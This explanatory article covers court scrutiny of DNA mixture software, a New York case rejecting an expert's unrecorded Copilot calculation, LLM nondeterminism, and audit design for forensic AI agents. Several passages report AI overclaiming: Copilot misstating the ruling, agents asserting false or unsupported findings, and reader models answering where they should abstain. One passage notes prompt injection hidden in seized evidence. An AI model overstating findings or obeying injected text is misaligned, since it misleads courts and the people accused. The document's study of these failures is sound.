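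In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed that decision. If prosecutors rely on new DNA software of this kind, a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can get the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which keeps them confidential. In assessing that need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court could protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. The appellate judges sent the question of whether TrueAllele works back to the trial judge, to decide after the defense had examined the code.

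The prosecution's argument for doing without the code was stronger than the company's terms for inspecting it. The prosecution had 36 validation studies, and in many of them testers ran TrueAllele on samples from known contributors. A working group that writes guidelines for American DNA laboratories calls for such testing and does not require code review. Perlin added that anyone could try the program online without buying it, and 18 courts had already turned down requests to examine the code independently.

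The judges answered that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had advised on the seventh. The other courts had relied on his testimony and on one another, and the opinion calls the result a "house of cards". The judges added that no study had checked whether the code carried out the published method correctly. Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief in the case, pointed out that Cybergenetics had analyzed Pickett's samples with a newer version of the software than any the studies had tested.

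The judges' most ambitious argument was that testing can't settle the matter because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A breathalyzer reading can be checked against a blood sample, but nobody knows the "real" ratio for a swab from a gun. That is true of a single result, but the program can still be tested over many results. When a large number of mixtures are compared with people known not to have contributed to them, a sound program should produce ratios of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. An outside laboratory can run this test without seeing any code. However, the test could easily miss a rare fault, even if that fault affected the sample from Pickett's case.

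His lawyers also complained that TrueAllele was likely to return very different ratios when the same sample was tested again. The judges noted the complaint but did not require identical output for the evidence to be used, and courts elsewhere that found TrueAllele reliable had not required it either. American courts have so far accepted a method that gives a slightly different number each time.

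On trade secrets, the judges observed that companies in patent disputes routinely show each other source code under protective orders. A model order from the federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases, contains no automatic fine. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler had already argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognize a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases at all, because trade-secret law exists to stop business competitors from stealing ideas and a defendant is rarely a competitor. A protective order can deal with the remaining risk of a leak.

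Pickett met his burden with a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed two other DNA programs. A defendant who can't find or pay such an expert will struggle to show a particularized need. Under Wexler's rule, he wouldn't have to overcome a privilege first.

### What code review and testing have each found

The best evidence for code review comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's crime laboratory developed in 2010 and used in about 1,350 criminal investigations. For years the laboratory refused to let defense experts see the code. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant to a Daubert hearing in *U.S. v. Johnson*, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, and the defense team got access under a protective order.

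Its experts found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which appeared in none of the published descriptions of FST. For each locus, it added up the frequencies of the detected alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, the program left that locus out of the calculation without notifying the user. At such a locus, the sample contains nearly all the common alleles, so most people would fit. Somebody with a rare allele that is missing from the sample would not fit, so leaving out the locus can discard evidence that would help an innocent defendant.

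Matthews and colleagues then ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures that the laboratory had made for its own validation study. The function removed data from 104 of them, or 23.7 percent, which skewed results toward including people who had not contributed. The researchers found no sign that anybody had intended to disadvantage defendants. Some of the researchers are defense lawyers or have worked as defense experts, so they had an interest in the result. But anyone can check their figures by running the code, which Caproni made public in 2017 at the request of the news organization ProPublica, as its *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports.

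The laboratory appears to have added the function between April and June 2011, when it took FST offline just after launch to fix other problems. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An official later swore that no notice was needed because the change "did not affect the methodology". The validation study could not have exposed a function added later, but if the laboratory had rerun its 439 mixtures on the modified version and compared the ratios, it would probably have noticed that something had changed. Defense experts needed the code to find the function because the laboratory had neither repeated its own tests nor let outsiders run them.

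STRmix's record gives more support to testing. Its developers list fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio, most of them slightly. An outside laboratory found one by repeating the calculations by hand. Another came to light without anyone having to read the code, when Queensland's health department raised a problem with a case in December 2014. The developers say they know of no false inclusion from this fault, but admit that the original validation had not tested the rare circumstances that caused it.

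The *Pickett* judges were somewhat inconsistent about STRmix's code errors. They wrote that the errors came to light after a court forced the company to reveal the code, but two pages later they conceded that testing had found them first. They also wrote that reviewers had uncovered "false results in sixty cases", though according to the newspaper report behind that claim, quoted in a footnote, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. Within two weeks of the decision, STRmix (2021) published a correction of statements about its software in several of the briefs. The defense did have some direct evidence, since Adams said that he had read the code in 2015 and found possible problems he could not have learned of any other way.

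A later STRmix fault shows why change logs matter. Some versions could not count past 2,147,483,647 steps. Most runs that exceeded the limit stopped with an error message, but a few finished with the wrong weights, usually making the ratio too low, which could have wrongly excluded someone who had contributed DNA. The programmers had fixed the problem in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A validation study of the repaired version would not have shown a court whether the next version worked correctly. A second party needs to know which version produced the result and what has changed since the last tested version.

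### Courts that admitted the software

Most courts have sided with the developers. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal trial judge in Michigan excluded STRmix evidence in 2019, stressing the need for reviews independent of the developers. The New Jersey judges quoted that decision in *Pickett*. A month later, in March 2021, a federal appeals court reversed the Michigan ruling and held that STRmix satisfied the Daubert test. The appeals court was deciding whether a jury could hear the evidence, while *Pickett* concerned what the defense may examine beforehand. A court could therefore follow both decisions by giving the defense the code and still admitting the result.

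In New York, the defendant John Wakefield argued that he had a right to confront TrueAllele's source code because it was in effect a witness against him. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2019, according to the New York Appellate Digest. The judges considered the witness to be TrueAllele's developer, Perlin, who had testified. They also noted that Wakefield had not asked for the code during the trial. But cross-examining a programmer won't reveal a fault he doesn't know about, and the version of FST with the undisclosed function was in use for about five years before an outsider saw its code.

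In August 2025, *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial*, in Criminal Legal News, described most courts as still reluctant to question the developers' claims, although some had begun to look more closely. Defending STRmix in a New Jersey case after *Pickett*, the State complained in a brief that most of the defense experts had "never even bothered to try" the program. If true, the criticism is fair, because an expert who has demanded the code to look for faults should also be willing to run the program on samples with known answers.

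### Two programs and one plastic bag

A federal drug case in California allowed a comparison between rival programs, which neither side in *Pickett* had requested. *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (Thompson, 2023) reports both programs' results for a faint DNA mixture on a plastic bag. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more likely if the defendant had not contributed. TrueAllele put the figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Both results favored the defendant, but TrueAllele's figure was at least 50,000 times as large.

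Both results favored the defendant, so the prosecution, advised by William Thompson, asked for a Daubert hearing to keep the DNA evidence out. The judge never ruled. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) write in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and that the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

Much of the gap came from the choice of which peaks to use. Instruments produce small false peaks, so laboratories usually ignore any peak below a set height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu). The laboratory that ran STRmix used a threshold of 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele, which models the background noise instead of cutting it off, used 210 peaks at all 21 loci.

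Both groups of developers reran STRmix with other settings. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues replied for the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). The table combines their results with those of Perlin's group. Each figure shows how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant did not contribute to the mixture than if they did.

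| Program and settings | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, 40 rfu, as reported in the case | 24 | Thompson |
| STRmix, 25 rfu, assuming two people | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix, 25 rfu, assuming three people | 20 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
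| STRmix, 10 rfu, assuming three people | 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| TrueAllele, no threshold | 1.2 to 16.7 million | Thompson |

Perlin and his co-authors conclude that the amount of data explains the difference, since STRmix's result gets close to TrueAllele's when it has more peaks. That seems broadly right, but their figures don't rise steadily. STRmix gave 30.5 million with 38 peaks at 20 rfu, but only 4.8 million with 54 peaks at 10 rfu. The number of people the analyst assumes also greatly affects the result. At 25 rfu, assuming a third person, of whom Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign in the data, cut the figure from 125,000 to 20.

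Reading the source code would not have revealed any of this, because the laboratory chose its threshold when it validated the instrument, long before the case, and the analyst assumed two contributors. STRmix could have run without error and still reported 24. People noticed the problem because the second program was based on different choices.

It could not show which figure was better. Kalafut and colleagues compare the situation to two weather forecasters who disagree. A listener learns nothing about tomorrow's weather from their disagreement unless she knows how often each has been right. Lowering the threshold may add real alleles or noise, and the resulting ratio doesn't show which. There were 11 more alleles between 25 and 40 rfu; 4 matched the defendant and 7 did not.

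Thompson recommends that analysts repeat such analyses with several thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree, calculating that this could leave an analyst with a dozen ratios and no principled way to choose, and they warn against picking a convenient one. That is a good reason to fix the reported setting in advance, but a weaker reason for not telling the other side how much the result depends on it. A judge who hears only "24" does not know that plausible alternatives run from 4 to 30 million. Both groups of developers found this out by doing roughly what Thompson had suggested.

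In another case, the two programs may have given conflicting results on whether there was a match. Prosecutors in New York charged Oral Hillary with murdering a boy, and STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of Hillary's DNA being under the boy's fingernails. Kalafut and colleagues quote a 2014 email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. A judge acquitted Hillary in 2016.

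Such conflicts seem to be uncommon on samples that laboratories prepare themselves. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 mock samples with two to four contributors. The two programs reached the same broad result (supportive, not supportive or inconclusive) about 91 percent of the time. EuroForMix, an open-source program, usually gives results within a factor of ten of STRmix's on mixtures, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*. Having an open-source alternative also makes it harder to argue that this kind of software has to be secret.

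A defendant with an unusually faint DNA sample needs other people's test data to learn how often a program errs on samples like his. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, as ISHI News reported in *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*. The draft drew almost 450 pages of comments, and NIST published the final version in 2024 with several newer studies and updated data.

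## Matter of Weber: a damages figure the court could not reproduce

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge heard a case in which an expert had used a chatbot and kept no record of using it. The chatbot's answers, like those of DNA mixture programs, varied from run to run.

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust's assets came to include a vacation property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated how much the trust would have had if it had sold the property in 2004 and invested the proceeds in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mix of American stocks and bonds. He assumed the sale would have brought in $250,000 after costs.

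Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a large language model chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, name the sources behind Copilot's output, or explain how Copilot produces an answer. So Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court (New York's court for wills and estates) in Saratoga County asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the fund on December 31, 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. None of them matched Ranson's figure, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King, the law firm that represented the trustee.

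The highest and lowest answers were at least $2,790 apart, or about 0.3 percent. Schopf conceded that the difference was small, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and it recommended having an expert check its work. Copilot's answers about itself are very weak evidence of its reliability. When Bond, Schoeneck & King later asked it to summarize the ruling, it replied that the court had found the use of Copilot appropriate.

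### What the court held

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose that evidence is AI-generated before they introduce it, and that the evidence should go through a Frye hearing on whether the field generally accepts the method. The judge decides the hearing's scope. Ranson had insisted that his field accepts tools like Copilot, but he couldn't name a publication that supported him.

Variation in a tool's results can't by itself be a good reason to reject the tool in New York. Schopf cited a 2022 decision in which the state's highest court accepted TrueAllele, whose results also vary. In that case, a full Frye hearing had given the court an account of the mathematics and the published studies, but nobody had offered Schopf anything comparable about Copilot.

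The ruling has limited reach. Schopf had already found that Susan Weber had not breached her duties and that Ranson's calculations were unreliable for other reasons, so Owen would have lost even if Ranson had never used Copilot. Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* points out that the duty Schopf announced applies on its face only to Surrogate's Court. The duty may not even cover Ranson's report, because it concerns material that AI generates, which Schopf distinguished from material that people prepare with AI's help. An expert who works out a figure and then checks it with a chatbot seems to be preparing the second kind.

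A federal judge was less strict about a similar use. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.* (2025), a man sued over an axe whose head had come off and hit him in the face. His expert thought the maker should have pinned the head to the handle. After writing his report, the expert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head and was "quite amazed" that it agreed with him. Judge Gary Brown let him testify because his opinion rested on decades of experience in joining materials, and similar tools with such a pin were already on sale. The defendant could dispute both grounds without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

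In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks Schopf didn't need a special rule for AI, because experts already have a duty to explain their methods and anyone can work out an investment return with a calculator or a spreadsheet. He seems right about the calculation, but a duty to disclose AI use gives the other side earlier notice. Ranson's use of Copilot came out only in testimony.

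### The same sum with stated inputs

The value of an investment after n years is

V = P × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + rₙ)

where P is the amount invested and each r is the fund's return in one year. Vanguard reported to American regulators that $10,000 invested in the fund's Investor Shares at the end of 2004 had become $19,568 by the end of 2014. At that rate, $250,000 would have become $489,200. The website Total Real Returns lists the fund's returns for the next six years as 0.36, 8.64, 13.75, −2.98, 21.67 and 16.26 percent. Multiplying these through gives about $833,000 at the end of 2020.

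Copilot's answers were for a date only one month later, but they were all about 14 percent higher. The fund returned 14.08 percent in the whole of 2021, which would have brought the total to about $950,000, so Copilot probably counted the full year when the question asked only for January. Without a record of its steps, this remains a guess. The year in the question may have been a mistake, because the trust sold the property in January 2022. Either way, Schopf objected to a variation of 0.3 percent when all three answers were apparently wrong by much more.

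He did find serious errors where Ranson had stated his inputs. Ranson started his calculation at the end of 2004, but the trust didn't get the property until 2008. If the same formula starts at the end of 2007, the result falls from about $833,000 to about $675,000, a change more than 50 times as large as the spread in Copilot's answers. Ranson's supplemental report also left out the $485,000 from the actual sale, although the trust's loss, if any, is the difference between what it would have had and what it got.

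Stated inputs also let readers check the judge's criticisms. Schopf criticized Ranson for assuming closing costs of $20,000 when the real ones were $38,070, but those were for a $485,000 sale, or 7.8 percent of the price. Ranson's figures imply a sale at $270,000, and the same percentage of that is about $21,200, so his assumption was reasonable. Schopf also complained that Ranson had ignored the fund's management fees, but this complaint fails if Ranson used Vanguard's published returns, which are already net of fees. In 2014, two classes of shares in the same fund returned 9.84 and 9.99 percent, and the gap matches the difference in their fees.

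The missing record was therefore a much worse defect than the variation in Copilot's output. If Ranson had written out his formula, start date, end date and source of returns, Susan Weber's lawyers could have quickly corrected each of them, whatever figure Copilot produced.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random, favoring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should in principle give the same text every time. Copilot probably wasn't running at temperature zero on the court's computers, and it may have drawn on different web pages for each query, either of which could explain why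 the three answers differed.

Output can vary even at temperature zero because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and does the same three more times, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 16, then 1,016, which it rounds to 1,020. If this total is one token's score and a rival token scores 1,010, the order of addition decides which token the model writes. Real machines keep more digits, so this matters only when two scores are nearly tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

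The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main cause. It also shows that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish, which many engineers had blamed, normally has no effect, because the calculations behind a model's output avoid the operations in which that order matters.

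Its researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between two runs doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong.

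As with Draft One, the provider may also change the model between uses. Ranson dated his supplemental report May 28, 2024, and Schopf ruled on October 10. The opinion doesn't record which version of Copilot either man used. Even if Ranson had remembered his prompt, Schopf might have entered it into a different model.

### Making output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" calculations, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. These calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning.

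Other developers took up the idea. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The average slowdown was about 34 percent. The mode also works above temperature zero because it ties random choices to a recorded seed. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A rival program, vLLM, has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as still in beta.

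Slower processing has probably held back wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's total output fell by 56 percent when one request that needed deterministic output was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a fixed size instead, so that the ordinary fast calculations always add numbers in the same order.

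The existing modes don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying batch size and other things a server changes as it runs. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, the modes of both programs failed in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. Many of these mismatches would not have changed a word of the text, but an expert who promises a court identical output should first test the exact model and settings. Qin and colleagues' own system, which has machine-checked proofs of determinism, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

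These modes help an expert who runs an open model on her own hardware, but users of a hosted chatbot usually can't turn them on. Even on her own hardware, a new graphics chip or software version can change the result. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider ran the model it promised, notes that an exact comparison works only if the model, software and device all stay the same.

### Rerun, replay and independent derivation

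A request to repeat a finding can mean any of three things. A rerun puts the same input through the same system to see whether the output is the same. A replay goes through the stored record of the original run, including the prompt, sources and steps, without running the model again. An independent derivation starts from the evidence and uses another method to check whether it leads to the same conclusion, as the formula above did with Vanguard's returns.

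If Susan Weber's lawyers had suspected that Ranson misreported Copilot's answer, they would have needed a replay, because no new query could show what had appeared on his screen in May. They would also have needed a replay to find out whether Copilot had misread a date. To show only that the figure was wrong, they needed an independent derivation, which would not have depended on the state of Copilot. If they suspected a fluke, they could have rerun the query and looked for variation, since 50 answers scattered between $700,000 and $1.2 million would have discredited any one of them.

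Rerunning a prompt on the same model under the same conditions is useful mainly for testing whether a stored record is genuine. If an expert submits a prompt and an answer, and the rerun returns that answer word for word, she is unlikely to have edited it. If the model's output normally varies, a different answer does not show that she did.

A deterministic Copilot might have shown Schopf $949,070.97 three times, just as the laptop agent returns the same wrong time on every rerun. He would then have lost his stated reason for doubting the figure, which would still have been about 14 percent too high. Still, the other side could examine a deterministic model more easily. A lawyer could change only the end date, from January 31 to December 31, 2021. If the answer stayed at $949,070.97, she would have good evidence that the model had ignored the month. If the model's answers varied, she would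 have to ask each question many times to separate the effect of the date from chance.

### When the model is gone before trial

Providers can withdraw products faster than courts resolve disputes. Owen Weber filed his objections in August 2022 and got his ruling more than two years later. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave users barely a month's notice that on September 14, 2026, it would switch off an Excel function that sent prompts to a language model. The function was a preview for people in Microsoft's test programs and was separate from the chatbot Ranson had used. Microsoft didn't make clear whether existing formulas in users' workbooks would keep working.

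Office Watch advised users to convert their results to fixed values before the deadline. This saves the number but overwrites the formula, which contains the prompt. An expert who followed the advice without copying the prompt elsewhere would be in Ranson's position, with a figure and no way to show where it came from. Microsoft had told users to choose Excel's ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reports that the company also advised against using the function for tasks with legal implications.

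Withdrawing a model makes a rerun impossible, but a replay is still possible if the expert saved the full record, and so is an independent derivation if the evidence survives. For a calculation like Ranson's, the expert can avoid the problem by asking the model to write a spreadsheet formula, checking it, and giving the court the spreadsheet, which will produce the same answer even after the model is withdrawn.

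That doesn't work when the finding depends on the model's own judgment, for example that 600 of an employee's 40,000 emails sound threatening. The employee's lawyer can read the 600 emails and disagree, but once the provider has withdrawn the model, she can't test how many harmless emails it would call threatening. An expert who expects a trial would do better to use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy of the model, software and settings.

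## Language-model agents that examine digital evidence

When a finding depends on a model's own judgment, a second party may need access to the model to test the finding. Developers of forensic agents try to minimize such findings. In the design they favor, deterministic tools copy, parse and search the evidence. The language model chooses which tool to run next and interprets the output, and each statement in its report cites a stored record that others can look up.

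Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, describes one such system in *Introducing Protocol SIFT*. The system connects Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to more than 200 forensic programs. An analyst might ask it to look for hidden programs in a copy of a computer's memory. The agent runs one tool that reads the operating system's list of running programs and another that searches the whole memory for traces of them. If a program turns up only in the search, something may have removed it from the list. Both results come from deterministic tools, so anyone with the memory copy can reproduce them, but the suspicion that malware is responsible comes from the model.

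Lee prohibits the model from reading raw bytes and summarizing them itself. A model may misread the bytes once and never do it again. A parser can have bugs too, but it makes the same mistake every time, so an expert who finds the mistake can work out which other results it affected.

Protocol SIFT logs the model's version, the prompt that triggered each action, the exact tool and its raw output. Lee warns that the model may still overstate what the tools found, so the analyst has to compare its summary with the raw output. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues show in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) that text inside seized material can also mislead a model that reads it, so an examiner has to check the model's output against the evidence.

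Practitioners generally leave the final decision to a person. In SANS Institute's October 2026 workshop, *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (2026), participants approve or reject each finding from the agent before it enters the case. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026), who led a practitioners' session at a digital forensics conference, held that examiners cannot delegate their duty to validate results. Sleuth Kit Labs, a software vendor, makes similar commitments in its *AI Principles for Digital Forensics and Investigations (DFIR)*, which also requires results to refer to the original source data.

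References of that kind make human review feasible. One agent ran 773 tool commands in a single investigation, and no examiner will read all that output. To approve a finding, the examiner only has to read the records it cites.

### Tracing a finding back to the disk

Suppose the agent that examined the employee's laptop had followed this design. When someone opens a document, Windows saves a small shortcut file. If the document is on a USB stick, the shortcut records when that copy was created. A second party could trace the finding back in four steps.

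1. The sentence. The agent's report states that the employee copied the price list to a USB stick at 02:14 on 14 January, and cites record 212.
2. The record. Record 212 is one row of output from a program that parses shortcut files. It contains the file name, the drive type ("removable") and the creation time, 02:14:07 on 14 January. It also carries the number of the tool call that produced it, 37.
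3. The command. Entry 37 in the tool log contains the exact command, the parser's version, the path of the shortcut file and a hash of the output.
4. The disk image. The path leads to a file in the image of the laptop's drive, and the image's hash matches the one in the custody record.

Some systems let findings refer only to registered evidence files. AppliedIR's *User Guide*, the manual for a forensic agent platform, requires analysts to register each file first, a step that computes its SHA-256 hash.

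The employee's expert can now hash the image, run the command from entry 37, hash the output and compare it with the log. She needs neither the model nor the company's help. She can learn from the parser's documentation that it reports times in UTC, and so find that the agent copied the value correctly but mistook its time zone.

Agents differ in how precisely they link each claim to a record. Mulder, an open-source agent by Caleb Evans, rejects any finding that does not cite a tool call in the log, according to its documentation. This blocks invented citations, but an agent could still misquote the output of a genuine tool call. To catch such errors, a smaller open-source tool, *witness*, requires every claim to name a record, a field and a value. A short program without a language model then rereads the record and compares the values. In a test on real memory data, it rejected a claim that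 gave a process number as 1233 when the record had 1332.

A correct quotation can still support a wrong conclusion. In the same test, a claim that a program had contacted an attacker's server on the internet included an accurate quotation from the record, but the address, 172.16.4.10, is in a range reserved for private networks. *witness* rejected this claim as well, because its developer had listed in advance what would disprove each type of finding. *witness* also holds back a claim if nobody has run the tool that could disprove it.

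The program would probably miss the time zone error, because the agent's 02:14 matches the record's 02:14. Catching it would require a rule about time zones. Programs like this one can check every quotation, but they catch only the errors of interpretation that someone anticipated.

In spring 2026, the SANS Institute ran a contest for forensic agents in which 90 incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations of 123 entries. Its announcement, *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), describes fabrication as "effectively ruled out" by safeguards in the entries' code. That is true of fabricated citations, but the winner's own figures show that false findings still occur.

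Evans tested the winner, Mulder, three times on a practice case from NIST with a published answer key of 20 facts. In the median run with its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, Mulder found at least related evidence for 95 percent of the facts but stated the exact fact, such as a serial number or a timestamp, for only 45 percent. Its false-positive rate, for claims that contradicted the key, was 10 percent. All of these runs used the rule against invented citations. The key is public and may have been in the model's training data, so results on a private company's laptop could be worse.

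The SANS Institute also reports that Mulder identified 119 of 143 signs of compromise when one judge ran it on his own test disk image.

Protocol SIFT++, the fifth-place entry, includes a component that reruns tools to try to disprove the agent's findings. When a judge reproduced one of its investigations, the agent withdrew a finding it had earlier marked as confirmed, that the system contained a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides itself in the operating system. The judge called this the most credible self-correction among the entries. But a person accused based on the earlier run would have faced a false finding marked as confirmed, and would have needed a rerun to learn that the agent could refute it.

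### Hash-chained tool logs

The expert's check relies on the tool log being the one the agent wrote. A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible by computing each entry's hash from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, record i is the i-th entry, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If somebody at the company alters the command in entry 37, h(37) changes, and so does every later hash, because each is computed from the one before it. In a log of 773 entries, 737 hashes would no longer match. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

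However, a computer can recalculate 737 hashes in a fraction of a second, so whoever alters the log could replace them all. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, a guide for operators of an agent system, describes a log that mixes a secret key into each hash, and advises operators to keep the key away from the disk that holds the log. This stops an intruder who can reach the log but not the key, but it doesn't help the employee, because the company has both. As with the disk image, she would need a copy of the final hash from the day the agent finished.

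A copy of the final hash also shows whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log. If the last 50 entries are deleted, the remaining chain still verifies because it has no record of its earlier length. *witness*'s developer discovered this weakness while attacking the program. The program now ties each report to the state of the chain when the report is issued, and raises an alarm if the chain no longer contains that state.

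A broken chain isn't proof of tampering, either. The documentation for *waxseal*, another logging tool, describes a production system that began hashing additional fields without recording which version each entry had used. All the old entries then failed verification, although nobody had altered them.

Like the hash of a disk image, a chain can show whether the log has changed, but not whether it was true to begin with or what was never logged. Gruber and Hilgert note in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that agents don't behave identically on every run. A company could therefore run its agent five times and hand over only the log that incriminates an employee, and that log would pass every check.

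### The evidence-binding experiment

A log can also be genuine and unaltered but fail to show what a citation refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tests how language models behave when this information is missing.

The researchers used saved runs of AI agents that had handled tasks such as paying bills in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to explain itself briefly and list the inputs it was relying on, using short identifiers such as "in-3". The 96 runs yielded 64 usable cases. In each case, the researchers used a fixed rule to pick one action and one value in it, such as the account number in a transfer.

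Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as forensic readers. For each case, they received a packet of records and had to identify whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient.

In one case, the agent opened a bill, and the log stored the bill's text as act-01.result. The text included the recipient's account number, UK12345678901234567890. The agent then sent money to that account and gave "in-3" as its basis. The complete record includes a table that links each identifier to a stored record, and one row maps in-3 to act-01.result, which establishes that the agent cited the bill. Without that row, a reader would still know that the bill contained the account number and that the agent cited in-3, but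 would have no record that in-3 referred to the bill.

The correct answer to the question about citations is the overlap of two sets:

cited sources = {earlier records that contain the value} ∩ {m(b) for each identifier b that the agent listed}

Here m is the table, so m(in-3) = act-01.result. Without the table, a reader can work out the set on the left but usually not the one on the right.

Every packet in this experiment contained the tool log and the agent's account of its actions. The researchers gave each of two readers all 64 cases in four versions, with or without the table and with either the original identifiers or random labels, for a total of 512 readings. They used the random labels to check whether a name like "in-3" encourages guessing.

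Yun and colleagues scored the answers in several ways. Agreement means the answer matches the complete record, including parts the reader never saw. Grounded correctness means the answer is exactly what the packet justifies. A reader also earns credit for grounded correctness by declining to answer when the packet doesn't justify an answer, which they call a justified abstention. An unsupported assertion is a definite answer that the packet cannot support.

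For the bill, Sonnet answered act-01.result both with and without the table. Both answers agree with the complete record, but only the one given with the table is grounded; the other is an unsupported assertion.

Readers needed the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In 18 of the other 36, the agent's list of inputs was missing, which is itself a finding. In the remaining 18, the packet was enough to show that no cited record contained the value. The table below covers the 28 cases with the original identifiers and with random labels.

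| Reader | Identifiers | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but matching the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | original | no | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | original | yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Luna | random | no | 14 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Luna | random | yes | 0 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | original | no | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
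| Sonnet | original | yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet | random | no | 2 | 0 | 26 | 20 |
| Sonnet | random | yes | 0 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

Without the table and with the original identifiers, Sonnet should have abstained in 28 cases but did so in only two. Of its 26 definite answers, 22 were right. The researchers don't explain how it guessed so well. Perhaps it matched the cited input to the only earlier record that contained the value. That is a sensible way to guess, but in 4 of the 28 cases the agent hadn't cited any record that contained the value, so a reader who always reasoned this way would have been wrong in those four.

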